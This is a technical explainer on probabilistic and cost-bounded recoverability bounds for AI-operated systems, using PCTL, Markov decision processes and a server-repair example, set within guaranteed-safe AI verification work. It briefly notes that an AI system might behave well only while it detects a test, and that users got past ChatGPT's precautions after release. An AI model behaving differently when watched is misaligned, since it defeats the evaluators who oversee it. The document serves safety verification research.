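# Probabilistic and Cost-Bounded Recoverability in Stochastic World Models

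## What a recoverability bound says

A recoverability bound limits how unlikely, slow or costly a system's return to an acceptable condition can be after something, such as a hardware fault, an operator's mistake or an action by an AI system, has pushed it out of that condition. For example, a bound might be that a hospital's records system returns to normal service with probability at least 0.99, or that it does so within eight hours with probability at least 0.95. These bounds hold relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the environment changes and how probable each change is. Such a model is called stochastic because the same action, taken twice in the same circumstances, can have different results.

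Reliability engineers have computed quantities like these for decades, mostly for machines that wear out and break. Interest from AI safety researchers is newer, and much of it comes from a proposal called guaranteed-safe AI.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components: a world model; a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces checkable evidence that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The best evidence is a formal proof, but if nobody can find one, a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification is acceptable.

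Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can miss a failure, that conditions of use drift away from test conditions, and that a system might behave well only while it detects signs of a test. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. A guarantee that rests on a model, however, is only as good as the model. They therefore require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the pessimistic side if it errs at all. Critics doubt that anyone can build so complete a model of an open-ended environment.

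They also give a simple way to account for errors in the model. Suppose an engineer has proved that a system meets its specification over n steps, and has reason to think that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Confidence that the real system will meet the specification should then be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 0.37, even though the proof is valid.

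The most useful part of the proposal for judging a claimed bound may be its scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a record of forty successful backup restores would also rank low. A proven upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

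Nobody has produced a guarantee of this strength for a leading general-purpose AI system. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes "guaranteed safety by design", but its contributors accept that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Work on narrower targets is further along. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent working in a computer terminal or calling software tools will violate a security policy, even though the detectors that enforce the policy sometimes fail. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model from experience and build a symbolic abstraction alongside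 it that a verifier can reason about formally.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme in this area called Safeguarded AI. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled its work on specialised AI systems because general frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went into the verification toolkit. The programme also gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers and turned to protecting critical systems, starting with cybersecurity. It runs to the end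 of 2027.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, still describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims" and counterfactual queries. (A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time.) It gives as an example an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Among the kinds of proof the toolkit should handle, Ammann names the reach-avoid supermartingale. This is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The expected number falls at each step until the system reaches its target, and the forbidden states have numbers so high that the system is unlikely to reach them. If the target is the safe set and the forbidden region is permanent loss, the result is a proof about recovery. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists, among the teams active in 2026, one working on supermartingale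 proofs for temporal logic and another on modelling and verifying stochastic systems.

### Why require a return

Most specifications in this literature require a system to avoid some harm, such as a car hitting someone or an agent leaking a file. Recoverability matters because avoidance sometimes fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the safety of learned world models, defines a system as recoverable if it has a "feasible and timely" route from a degraded condition to an acceptable one. The survey pairs recoverability with fidelity, which is how well the model preserves the distinctions on which a safe choice depends. Fidelity makes an unsafe choice less likely, and recoverability limits the damage when prediction and prevention have both failed.

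There is also a practical reason to specify return to normal service. Suppose each change an AI agent makes to a server has an independent 1% chance of knocking it out of normal service. Over a hundred changes, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the specification is that the server must never leave normal service, only an agent that makes no changes is certain to meet it. Allowing a small probability of leaving would still count a ten-minute slowdown and the destruction of the only copy of the data as the same event. A specification about return distinguishes them because the server can recover from the slowdown but cannot recover the data.

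A recoverability bound does not replace avoidance. A server that is back in service may have leaked its customers' records while it was down. The specification can either record the leak as part of the state, so that a server whose records have leaked is never again "safe", or keep a separate avoidance requirement for leaks. Otherwise, the bound can hold even though customers' records have leaked.

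The survey's definition also needs numbers before anyone can check it. A path that works once in a million attempts still exists. "Feasible" doesn't specify who has to take the path or how likely they must be to succeed, and "timely" doesn't specify a deadline.

### States, actions and policies

The simplest probabilistic world model is a *Markov chain*, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the states that may come next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so the state must include anything in the past that affects what happens next.

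A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds decisions to a Markov chain. In each state someone chooses an available action, which sets the probabilities of the next state. Formally, an MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A(s) for each state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to s′. For each s and a, these probabilities sum to one over all s′. An MDP may also attach a cost to each action, such as money or hours.

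A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. People confuse policies with world models, especially when one neural network does both jobs. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by function, with a policy mapping what the agent knows to an action and a world model mapping a state and an action to the possible consequences. Two kinds of policy matter for recovery. The *operating policy* is the one the AI system follows while it does its task, and the *recovery policy* is the one someone would use to get the system back.

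For example, suppose an AI agent maintains a small server by making a series of changes. Occasionally a change leaves the server Degraded, meaning that it runs, but badly. The agent then has two possible repairs. Restore loads the latest backup, which is quick and usually works, but one time in a hundred it destroys both the backup and the server. Rebuild reinstalls everything, which takes four times as long and succeeds only half the time, but a failed attempt leaves things no worse.

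| State | Action | Time | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | a change by the AI agent | not counted | Normal 0.99, Degraded 0.01 |
| Degraded | Restore | 1 hour | Normal 0.90, Degraded 0.09, Lost 0.01 |
| Degraded | Rebuild | 4 hours | Normal 0.50, Degraded 0.50 |
| Lost | none that helps | – | Lost 1 |

The *safe set* is the set of states to which the system must be able to return. Whoever writes the specification chooses it, and here it contains only Normal. An operator who could tolerate a slow server might also include Degraded, which would remove most of the difficulty. A *lost state*, such as Lost, is one from which the probability of ever reaching the safe set is zero under every policy. Recoverability bounds are about states that are neither safe nor lost, such as Degraded.

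Recoverability bounds have a precedent in reliability engineering. Donatelli and Haddad recall a classical example whose states are working, degraded or failed, and where the standard measure is the probability of being in a failed state within a given interval of time. The system in their example only gets worse, whereas the server can be repaired, with a choice of repairs.

Fixing a policy removes the choice of action and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. "Always Restore" gives one chain and "always Rebuild" another. "Restore once, then always Rebuild" gives a third, whose states must include the number of attempts so far because the policy depends on it. An event has a single probability only once the policy is fixed. The chance that the server returns from Degraded differs between "always Restore" and "always Rebuild", so a bound on that chance must specify which policies it covers.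 The usual convention for an MDP is that the bound must hold under every policy, which a verifier checks by computing the lowest or highest probability that any policy gives. Someone planning a recovery may need only one policy that meets the bound.

### Reading a bound aloud

Such statements are usually written in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. Dalrymple and colleagues name it as one language for expressing a safety specification. Three formulas cover most of what a recoverability bound needs.

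P≥0.95 [F safe]

The formula means that, from the current state, the system eventually reaches the safe set with probability at least 0.95. F stands for "eventually" (as in "finally" or "future"), and P with its subscript gives the bound on the probability.

P≥0.95 [F≤4 safe]

"From here, the probability that the system reaches the safe set within four steps is at least 0.95."

E≤3 [F safe]

An expected-cost bound of 3 means that, from the current state, the expected cost accumulated before the system reaches the safe set is at most 3. The expected cost is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the server, the natural cost is hours of repair, so the expected repair time is at most three hours. Hansson and Jonsson's logic had no costs. The expected-cost operator, written E here and R in some software, is a later extension.

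PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false of a single state, and path formulas, which are true or false of one possible sequence of future states. State formulas start from labels, such as "safe", and combine them with "not" and "and". Path formulas use X ("in the next step") and U ("until"), with or without a limit on the number of steps. F ("eventually") is shorthand for an "until" with no condition on the earlier states, so "eventually safe" means "true until safe", where "true" holds in every state. G ("always") can be defined from F, because a path is always safe exactly when it never reaches an unsafe state. P≥0.95 [G safe] is therefore the same requirement as P≤0.05 [F not safe].

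The P operator joins the layers. To decide whether P≥p [...] holds in a state of a Markov chain, a verifier adds up the probabilities of all the paths from that state that satisfy the formula in the brackets and compares the total with p. In Normal, for instance, P≥0.98 [X safe] is true because the next change leaves the server in Normal with probability 0.99. With a threshold of 0.995, the formula would be false. Katoen's lecture notes, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, describe this interpretation as Boolean, meaning that a state either satisfies a formula or does not.

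Some details trip people up. F counts the present moment, so P≥0.95 [F safe] is true in Normal whatever the repairs are like, simply because the server is already there. An author who checks the formula only in the starting state has checked nothing. One remedy is to check it in Degraded. Another is to put one formula inside another, which PCTL allows:

P≥0.999 [G P≥0.95 [F safe]]

The bound "With probability at least 0.999, the system never enters a state from which its chance of return is below 0.95" is not trivial in Normal, because it covers every state the server might reach from there. Dalrymple and colleagues note that reward functions, which much of AI safety uses to describe desired behaviour, typically cannot express properties written in such logics.

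The deadline in the second formula counts steps, and the server's steps vary in length. Restore takes one hour and Rebuild four, so four steps might take four hours or sixteen. For a deadline in hours, the model has to record how long each action takes, and the limit then applies to the total time.

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, a "safety" property is one whose violation always shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour. Eventual return is not a safety property in this sense, because an operator who has waited a week for the server cannot tell from the wait alone that it will never come back. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it one, since the operator can tell when the hour is over whether the server came back in time. Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" in a broader sense than this, so both versions fit within their proposal.

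Checking a formula on a four-row model takes only small equations, but larger models require approximation. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) checked whether an agent playing Atari games would stay out of unsafe states for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − ε, written P≥1−ε [G≤n safe] in the notation above. They combined the agent's fixed policy with a world model that a neural network had learned from play. The resulting transition system was much too big to check exactly, so they simulated many futures and counted the safe ones. Estimating a probability to within a margin η, with confidence 1 − δ, requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2η²) simulated futures, or about 26,500 for a margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence. This formula applies when the simulated futures come from the game's true dynamics, which the learned model only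 approximates. Goodall and Belardinelli left a bound on the difference to future work. They estimated the probability of avoiding unsafe states, but the same counting method works for return within a deadline.

### What to ask about the server

Four rows leave a surprising amount undecided. Anyone who wants a recoverability bound for this server has to settle at least the following.

- Restore can lose the server for good and Rebuild cannot. Should the specification require that the server return with certainty, with high probability, or only that return remain possible?
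- Suppose the agent carries on with other work and repairs nothing. Does it count that an engineer could have stepped in, and if so, must the engineer be on call?
- How many hours does a recovery take on average, and what does "average" mean if some attempts end in Lost? How bad are the worst cases?
- Which repair is better when the server has to be back within four hours? Does the answer change if the operator can wait a day?
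- The agent makes change after change. If the probability of ever reaching Lost in a year must stay under some limit, how much of that risk may any one change use up?
- What should a monitor check before it lets a change through, and what backup policy takes over when it refuses?
- The 0.01 in the Restore row is somebody's estimate. Does the bound survive if the true figure might be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.03?
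- An attacker might corrupt the backups just before the agent needs them, or the server might fail in a way that none of the three states describes. What is the bound worth then?
- Why 0.95 and not 0.999, who gets to choose, and how many rehearsed repairs would it take to show that the table is right?

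## Choosing between certain, probable and possible return

Of the two repairs, only Restore can destroy the server. Whether a bound distinguishes them depends on whether it requires return to be certain, probable or only possible. PCTL has a formula for each requirement.

P>0 [F safe]

Return is *possible*: at least one sequence of events with positive probability leads back to the safe set.

P≥1 [F safe]

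Return is *almost sure*: the system gets back with probability one.

P≥0.99 [F safe]

Return is *probable*, with a threshold that the author of the bound has to choose (0.99 in this case).

Once the operator chooses a repair policy, the server is a Markov chain, and each formula is either true or false in Degraded. A bound can either assume a good repair policy or be required to hold even under a bad one, and this is a separate choice.

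"Almost sure" is slightly weaker than "certain". Under always Rebuild, an endless run of failed attempts is possible in the model, but its probability is the limit of 0.5ⁿ, which is zero. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) compares three definitions of self-stabilization, the ability of a computer network to resume correct behaviour from any starting state. The strict definition requires every execution to reach correct behaviour, the probabilistic one requires this with probability one, and the weak one requires only that at least one execution gets there. The strict definition matters when an opponent picks what happens next, but when chance does, people normally use "certain" to mean probability one.

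### The probability of return under one repair policy

Let x be the probability that the server ever gets from Degraded back to Normal under always Restore. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.90. With probability 0.09 the server is still Degraded, and because a Markov chain has no memory, its chance of return is x again. With probability 0.01 it is Lost, and its chance is zero. So

x = 0.90 + 0.09x + 0.01 × 0,

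which gives 0.91x = 0.90 and x ≈ 0.989. For always Rebuild the equation is x = 0.5 + 0.5x, so x = 1. An operator who tries Restore once and then switches to Rebuild has a chance of 0.90 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.99.

| Repair policy | Probability of return from Degraded | Possible? | Almost sure? | At least 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Restore | 0.989 | yes | no | no |
| Restore once, then always Rebuild | 0.99 | yes | no | yes, with nothing to spare |
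| Always Rebuild | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

A larger chain has one equation and one unknown per state. The unknown is 1 in every safe state and 0 in every lost state. In any other state, it is the average of the unknowns in the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each.

It is easy to forget to set the lost states to zero, and the computed probabilities can then be too high. The equation for Lost is y = y, because the server stays there, so any number satisfies it. If the solver returns y = 1, the equation for Restore becomes x = 0.90 + 0.09x + 0.01, which gives x = 1. The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution, and finding the lost states and setting them to zero first guarantees that the solver returns it.

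For a repair that the operator retries until it either works or destroys the system, the answer simplifies to

success / (success + loss),

where both are probabilities for a single attempt. For Restore this is 0.90 / 0.91. The inconclusive 0.09 drops out, since it only delays the result.

### Where each requirement is the wrong one

If Restore worked one time in a billion and destroyed the server every other time, return would still be possible, so P>0 [F safe] would still be true in Degraded. The formula is therefore nearly useless as a guarantee of recovery. It is useful for finding lost states, though, because those are exactly the states where no policy makes it true.

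Almost-sure return has the opposite fault. Suppose each attempt at Rebuild had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the server. The probability of return would be about 0.999999998, and the formula would be false. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call such a requirement "too restrictive for most environments". A robot helicopter can't repair itself after a crash, and there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will crash it. An engineer who insists on probability one therefore has to reject almost every physical system or leave the rare disasters out of the model. Leaving them out is worse, because the proof then depends on the omission.

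Requiring almost-sure return can also be too lenient. If Rebuild never did any damage but worked only one time in a billion, return would have probability one but would take four billion hours on average, or about 456,000 years. Ruling this out requires a limit on time or cost.

Rebuild's probability of one assumes that attempts are independent. If half of all faults were in the software, where reinstalling always works, and half were in the disk, where it never does, the first attempt would still succeed half the time. But retrying after a failure would never help, so the true probability of return would be 0.5. The two cases would look the same in records of first attempts, so a claim of almost-sure return through repeated attempts should also rest on records of second and third attempts.

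A probability threshold avoids both extremes, but someone must justify its value. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose it. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the robot at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They therefore enforce a stricter condition that standard methods can handle, although the robot may then explore less efficiently.

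Near the threshold, a small error in an estimated probability can change whether an action passes. Restore's probability of return is 0.90 / 0.91, or about 0.989, so it just fails the 0.99 bound. If the chance of loss were 0.009 instead of 0.01, and the chance of staying Degraded were 0.001 higher, the probability of return would be 0.9901 and Restore would pass. Few operators are likely to know the failure rate of their backups that precisely.

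### Finding the best repair policy

With two repairs and one state to use them in, an operator can compare policies by hand. With thirty such states there are already more than a billion ways to assign a repair to each. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial on checking MDPs, describe the usual way round this, called value iteration. Write xₙ(s) for the highest probability of reaching the safe set from state s within n actions. Then x₀ is 1 in safe states and 0 elsewhere, and for every state outside the safe set

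xₙ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₙ₋₁(s′).

Each round looks one action further ahead and reuses the answers from the round before. For the server in Degraded, the first three rounds are:

| Actions left | Chance if Restore is next | Chance if Rebuild is next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.9810 | 0.9500 |
| 3 | 0.9883 | 0.9905 |

The best repair depends on the deadline. Restore is better with one or two actions left, and Rebuild is better from three onwards. After that, the distance from 1 halves with every round, so the values approach 1 without reaching it, and this recursion alone can never confirm P≥1 [F safe].

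A program commonly stops when a round changes no value by more than some small tolerance. Forejt and colleagues warn that the result can still differ from the true value by more than that tolerance. In their example, with a tolerance of 0.001, one value is still off by 0.0015. The error can be much larger. With the same tolerance and a harmless repair that works one time in a thousand, the first round gives 0.001, the second adds 0.000999, and the program stops and reports a probability of about 0.002, although the true value is 1.

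The recursion's values rise towards the true probability of return, so stopping early underestimates it. At worst, a good system fails the check. But if the same recursion computes the probability of reaching Lost, stopping early underestimates the risk, and a dangerous system can pass. Anyone checking a claimed bound should find out which probability the program computed.

Linear programming is an exact alternative that finds the smallest numbers satisfying a set of inequalities, one for each action in each state. For the server, the inequalities are x ≥ 0.90 + 0.09x and x ≥ 0.5 + 0.5x. These simplify to x ≥ 0.989 and x ≥ 1, so the answer is 1. Forejt and colleagues found that linear programming does not scale to the models they wanted to check, but value iteration does. The number of states is a poor predictor of how long value iteration takes. On their machine, a network-protocol model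 with about 1.9 million states needed 345 rounds and 17 seconds, while a consensus-protocol model with 166,000 states needed more than 70,000 rounds and six minutes.

Either way, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does as well on the plain probability of eventual return as any policy that uses memory or randomness.

### Almost-sure return without the numbers

To find the states from which almost-sure return is achievable, a program doesn't need the probabilities at all, only a record of which transitions can happen. The method dates from the 1990s. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, worked out how hard it is to check finite probabilistic programs against their specifications, and Forejt and colleagues refer readers to Luca de Alfaro's doctoral thesis for the details on MDPs. It works by deleting states:

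1. Start with every state as a candidate.
2. Cross out every action that has any chance of leading to a state that is no longer a candidate.
3. Delete every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the safe set. Safe states always stay.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

On the server, the first pass crosses out no actions but deletes Lost because no path leads from there to Normal. The second pass crosses out Restore because it can lead to Lost. Degraded stays because it still has Rebuild, which can reach Normal, and the procedure ends. Without Rebuild, the second pass would leave Degraded with no actions and delete it too.

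*Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) gives a short proof that the system can reach the target with probability 1 from every state in this kind of set. In each surviving state, the operator chooses an action that starts a shortest path to the target. No random outcome can take the system out of the set, and every state in it has some chance of leading to the target. If the set has n states, there is a number q > 0 such that the system reaches the target within any n steps with probability at least q. The probability that it has not arrived after k such stretches is then at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The shortest path matters because an operator could otherwise use only harmless actions, such as waiting, and never reach the target.

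By the same reasoning, if return is possible from *every* state that the system can reach under a fixed policy, then in a finite chain it is almost sure. Always Rebuild meets this condition because the server can only be Normal or Degraded, and both have a path to Normal. Always Restore does not, because the server can also be Lost, which has no path to Normal. Devismes and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks in which chance decides which computers act next. They also give an example of how it fails without chance, in which computers that must elect a leader all act at the same moment and cycle through the same configurations for ever. Making each computer toss a coin before it acts fixes the problem.

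Le Roux and Pérez (2017), in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, state that whether the best probability of return is exactly 0 or exactly 1 depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability. Lowering Restore's chance of loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore does not make it almost sure, but lowering it to zero does, because that removes a transition. A return probability such as 0.989 changes whenever the ratio of the success rate to the loss rate changes.

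An engineer with no failure data can therefore still settle the first two requirements from a diagram, but the answer for almost-sure return can depend on whether the diagram includes an arrow for a one-in-a-trillion event. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) extends the deletion method to models whose probabilities are uncertain. It also proves that if policies can bring the probability of return arbitrarily close to one, some policy achieves exactly one.

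In an infinite model, whether return has probability one can depend on the sizes of the transition probabilities, not only on which transitions are possible. Suppose a support team's backlog grows by one ticket an hour with probability 0.6 and shrinks by one with probability 0.4, with no upper limit. The backlog can always empty, but starting from one ticket, the probability that it ever does is only 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. If growth and shrinkage were equally likely, the same transitions would be possible, but this probability would be one.

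### Two definitions without a threshold

A Carnegie Mellon project, *Design-Time Computation of the Recoverability of a System*, uses possible return as its test. Its premise is that many software systems can tolerate a broken rule if they eventually recover, and that guaranteeing recovery may be easier than proving the software entirely correct. The analysis uses computation tree logic, the non-probabilistic logic that PCTL extends, to identify which violations still allow a return to a safe state. It also considers which returns need a person to step in.

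Such an analysis would show that the server can return from Degraded but not from Lost, which is useful at the design stage, before anyone has failure rates. It would not distinguish Restore from Rebuild as ways out of Degraded unless the analyst also checked whether return stays possible after every outcome of the repair.

Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, defines recoverability using rewards instead of a safe set. An MDP is recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. Dai argues that some irreversible changes are harmless or welcome, such as mixing cream into coffee, so recoverability should depend on whether an agent can obtain as much reward afterwards as before. Dai considers definitions based on revisiting a state, including Moldovan and Abbeel's, too narrow.

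If the server earns a reward of 1 for each step in Normal and 0 otherwise, its long-run average reward with Rebuild as the repair is about 0.98 starting from Normal or Degraded, and 0 starting from Lost. The server is therefore irrecoverable by Dai's definition, even though an operator who always uses Rebuild would never enter Lost from Normal or Degraded. The definition applies to the whole environment, so one state like Lost is enough to make it irrecoverable.

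Suppose the operator can buy a new, empty server after a loss. The long-run average is the same from every state, so the environment counts as recoverable under Dai's definition, although the customers' data are gone for good. A reward that counted the data would change this result. But a one-time event doesn't affect a long-run average, so even a ten-year outage makes no difference if normal service follows. Dai's definition suits the question of whether a learning agent can make a mistake and still do well in the end. For a bound on a particular system, the safe set has the advantage that someone must specify what has to be restored.

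### Touching the safe set and staying in it

All three formulas use F safe, which is true once the system reaches the safe set, regardless of what happens before or after.

An "until" formula restricts which states the system may pass through on the way to recovery. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *On the Connections Between PCTL and Dynamic Programming*, treat recovery as reaching a safe set while avoiding a bad one. If the bad states are those where the server has leaked its records, the bound is P≥0.99 [not leaked U safe]. The calculation is the same as before, except that every leaked state now counts as a failure to recover.

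Suppose the operator can also rent a replacement machine that runs perfectly for a day and then has to go back, leaving the server Degraded again. If the safe set includes the rented machine, an operator who rents one every other day satisfies P≥1 [F safe] without ever repairing anything, because the formula requires the system to reach the safe set but not to stay there.

Definitions of self-stabilization avoid this by requiring both convergence (the system reaches the target states) and closure (once there, it keeps behaving correctly). The deletion idea works again for an MDP. It starts with the safe set and repeatedly deletes every state in which each available action has some chance of leading out of the remaining set, until nothing changes. In the states that remain, someone can keep the system safe forever, so the bound should require a return to those states. The first pass deletes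 the rented machine. It also deletes Normal if the AI agent can only make another change there, since each change has a 1% chance of degrading the server. If the agent can also pause, Normal stays.

For physical systems, "for good" is usually too much to ask. Ramponi and colleagues point out that over an infinite run, a randomly disturbed system will almost surely leave any bounded region at some time. A more realistic bound asks for a return to a state in which the system is likely to stay safe for a set period. Forejt and colleagues give an example that, in the server's terms, reads

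P≥1 [F P>0.99 [G≤100 safe]].

The formula requires that the system almost surely reach a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. While the agent keeps making changes, even Normal fails the 99% condition, because the chance of 100 changes without trouble is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent pauses for 100 steps after each repair, the server meets the whole formula under Rebuild.

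Ordinary checking of a nested formula like this one considers each P operator separately, possibly with a different policy for each, but the server's operator needs a single policy that satisfies the whole formula. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, report that finding a policy for simple bounds on the probability of reaching a set takes polynomial time. For PCTL as a whole, they list the difficulty of the problem as unknown if policies may use memory and randomness. The server's formula is an easy case because the operator can follow the repair policy until the server reaches a state where it can stay safe, then switch to the policy that keeps it safe.

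## Deciding whose recovery counts

The server's chance of getting from Degraded back to Normal depends on who repairs it and what they can access. Someone who always picks Rebuild succeeds with probability 1, while an AI agent that ignores the fault leaves the server Degraded forever. Calling the server "recoverable" is therefore a claim about particular policies.

| Whose policy | What they do in Degraded | Probability of return |
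|---|---|---|
| The best conceivable | always Rebuild | 1 |
| The worst, if everyone has to try something | always Restore | 0.989 |
| The worst, if idling is an option | nothing | 0 |
| The AI agent's own | whatever it has learned to do | 0.989 if it always Restores, 0 if it carries on working |
| The staff's, without the AI or the backups | always Rebuild | 1 eventually, 0.75 within 8 hours, 0 within 2 hours |

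The last row assumes that only the AI agent's account can open the backups, so the staff must use Rebuild. Each attempt takes four hours, so they cannot finish one in two hours. In eight hours they can make two attempts, which gives a recovery probability of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

### Every policy, or at least one

By the usual PCTL convention, P≥0.99 [F safe] must hold under every policy. The manual page *The P operator* gives the same rule for PRISM, a widely used program that checks probabilistic models.

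In Degraded, always choosing Restore gives the lowest probability, which falls just below the threshold, so the formula is false. If we add an action called Wait, which leaves the server as it is, a policy that always waits never repairs anything. The lowest probability then drops to 0, and the bound fails for any threshold above 0. Real systems nearly always let people do nothing, so under the usual reading a bare P≥p [F safe] is false almost everywhere outside the safe set, however good the repairs are.

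The convention makes more sense in the settings it came from. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that the choices in an MDP can represent different things. In a network protocol, they might be the order in which the computers act. Nobody controls that order, so a guarantee that the network recovers from a fault should hold for every possible order. When the choices belong to people trying to repair something, it is more natural to ask whether some policy works. Kwiatkowska and Parker call the search for such a policy strategy synthesis, and it uses essentially the same calculation, with the highest probability in place of the lowest.

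PCTL can express "some policy" through a negation. As tutorial slides from the PRISM project set out, P<p [F safe] is true when even the best policy has a probability below p. So

¬P<0.99 [F safe]

is true when at least one policy reaches 0.99. It holds in Degraded because of Rebuild.

The same change rescues the nested formula P≥0.999 [G P≥0.95 [F safe]]. On an MDP with a Wait action, the inner part is false in Degraded, so the whole formula treats a repairable fault as if it were a permanent loss. Its author probably wanted

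P≥0.999 [G ¬P<0.95 [F safe]].

This requires that, under every operating policy, the system has a probability of at least 0.999 of staying in states from which some recovery policy would succeed with probability at least 0.95. It assumes the worst operating policy and the best recovery policy, which is usually right when an AI system operates the system and competent people repair it.

Assuming the best about repair can overstate recoverability, though. Kwiatkowska and Parker consider only cases where whoever chooses the actions can see the full state. Staff who cannot tell a Degraded server from a Normal one cannot follow the policy "Rebuild when Degraded", even though its probability of recovery in the model is 1.

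### A way back that nobody can find

Moldovan and Abbeel deal with a related problem, in which the robot doesn't know which model of the world is true. It has a belief β, which assigns a probability to each model it considers possible. An *outbound policy* πₒ controls the robot while it explores from its home state s₀. At some time T someone recalls it, and a *return policy* πᵣ takes over from S_T, the state it has reached. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

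there is a πᵣ such that E_β [ E_πₒ [ Pr(πᵣ gets from S_T to s₀) ] ] ≥ δ.

The inner average covers the places the robot might have reached in one model by the time of the recall, and the outer average covers the models.

The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.999 it comes after about 1,000 steps on average. Suppose that the AI agent keeps changing the server and uses Restore whenever the server is Degraded, and that staff who always Rebuild take over at the recall. By then, the server is Lost with probability about 0.10, so the agent's policy is 0.90-safe and no better. If the agent used Rebuild instead of Restore, its policy would be 1-safe. The staff's return policy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the risks the agent took before the recall.

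Moldovan and Abbeel reject three definitions that look simpler, giving a small counterexample to each. The most telling counterexample has two equally likely models. In both, the robot can leave its start state and has a sure way back, but that route goes through one neighbouring state in one model and a different neighbour in the other. A definition that requires only that each possible model contain a return policy would count leaving as perfectly safe, even though the robot would have to guess which route leads back.

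Suppose the server's operator has two backups, one sound and one corrupt, with no record of which is which, and loading the corrupt one destroys the server. In one model the first backup is sound, and in the other the second is. Each model has a policy that returns the server with probability 1, which is to load the sound backup. But the operator doesn't know which model is true, so any policy they can follow works half the time. The formula above gives 0.5 because "there is a πᵣ" stands outside the average over models, so a single policy has to do well across all of them. If the operator could test a backup before loading it, testing and then loading the sound one would work in both models. A return policy can therefore include finding out which model is true, as long as finding out does no damage.

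Replacing the belief with one average model can also give the wrong probability of return. In the earlier case, half of all faults are in the software, where Rebuild always works, and half are in the disk, where it never does. The true probability of return is 0.5, but in the average model every attempt has an independent 50% chance, so return is almost sure.

The remaining counterexample is against using lists of permitted states and actions. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two policies start with the same action, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to reach a dead end. The same problem arises with Restore at a threshold of 0.99. The policy that chooses Restore once and then always Rebuild passes, while the policy that always chooses Restore fails, so a rule that simply allows or forbids Restore in Degraded can't separate them.

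Using one return policy for all the models also makes the problem NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT into a world for the robot. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. The robot can leave a state only if that state's variable is true, and its belief gives every assignment equal probability. The robot has some chance of getting home exactly when a satisfying assignment exists, so a fast method for checking δ-safety would also solve 3SAT quickly.

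The stricter condition that they check instead uses the average model after all, but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome the possible models disagree about:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)) ],

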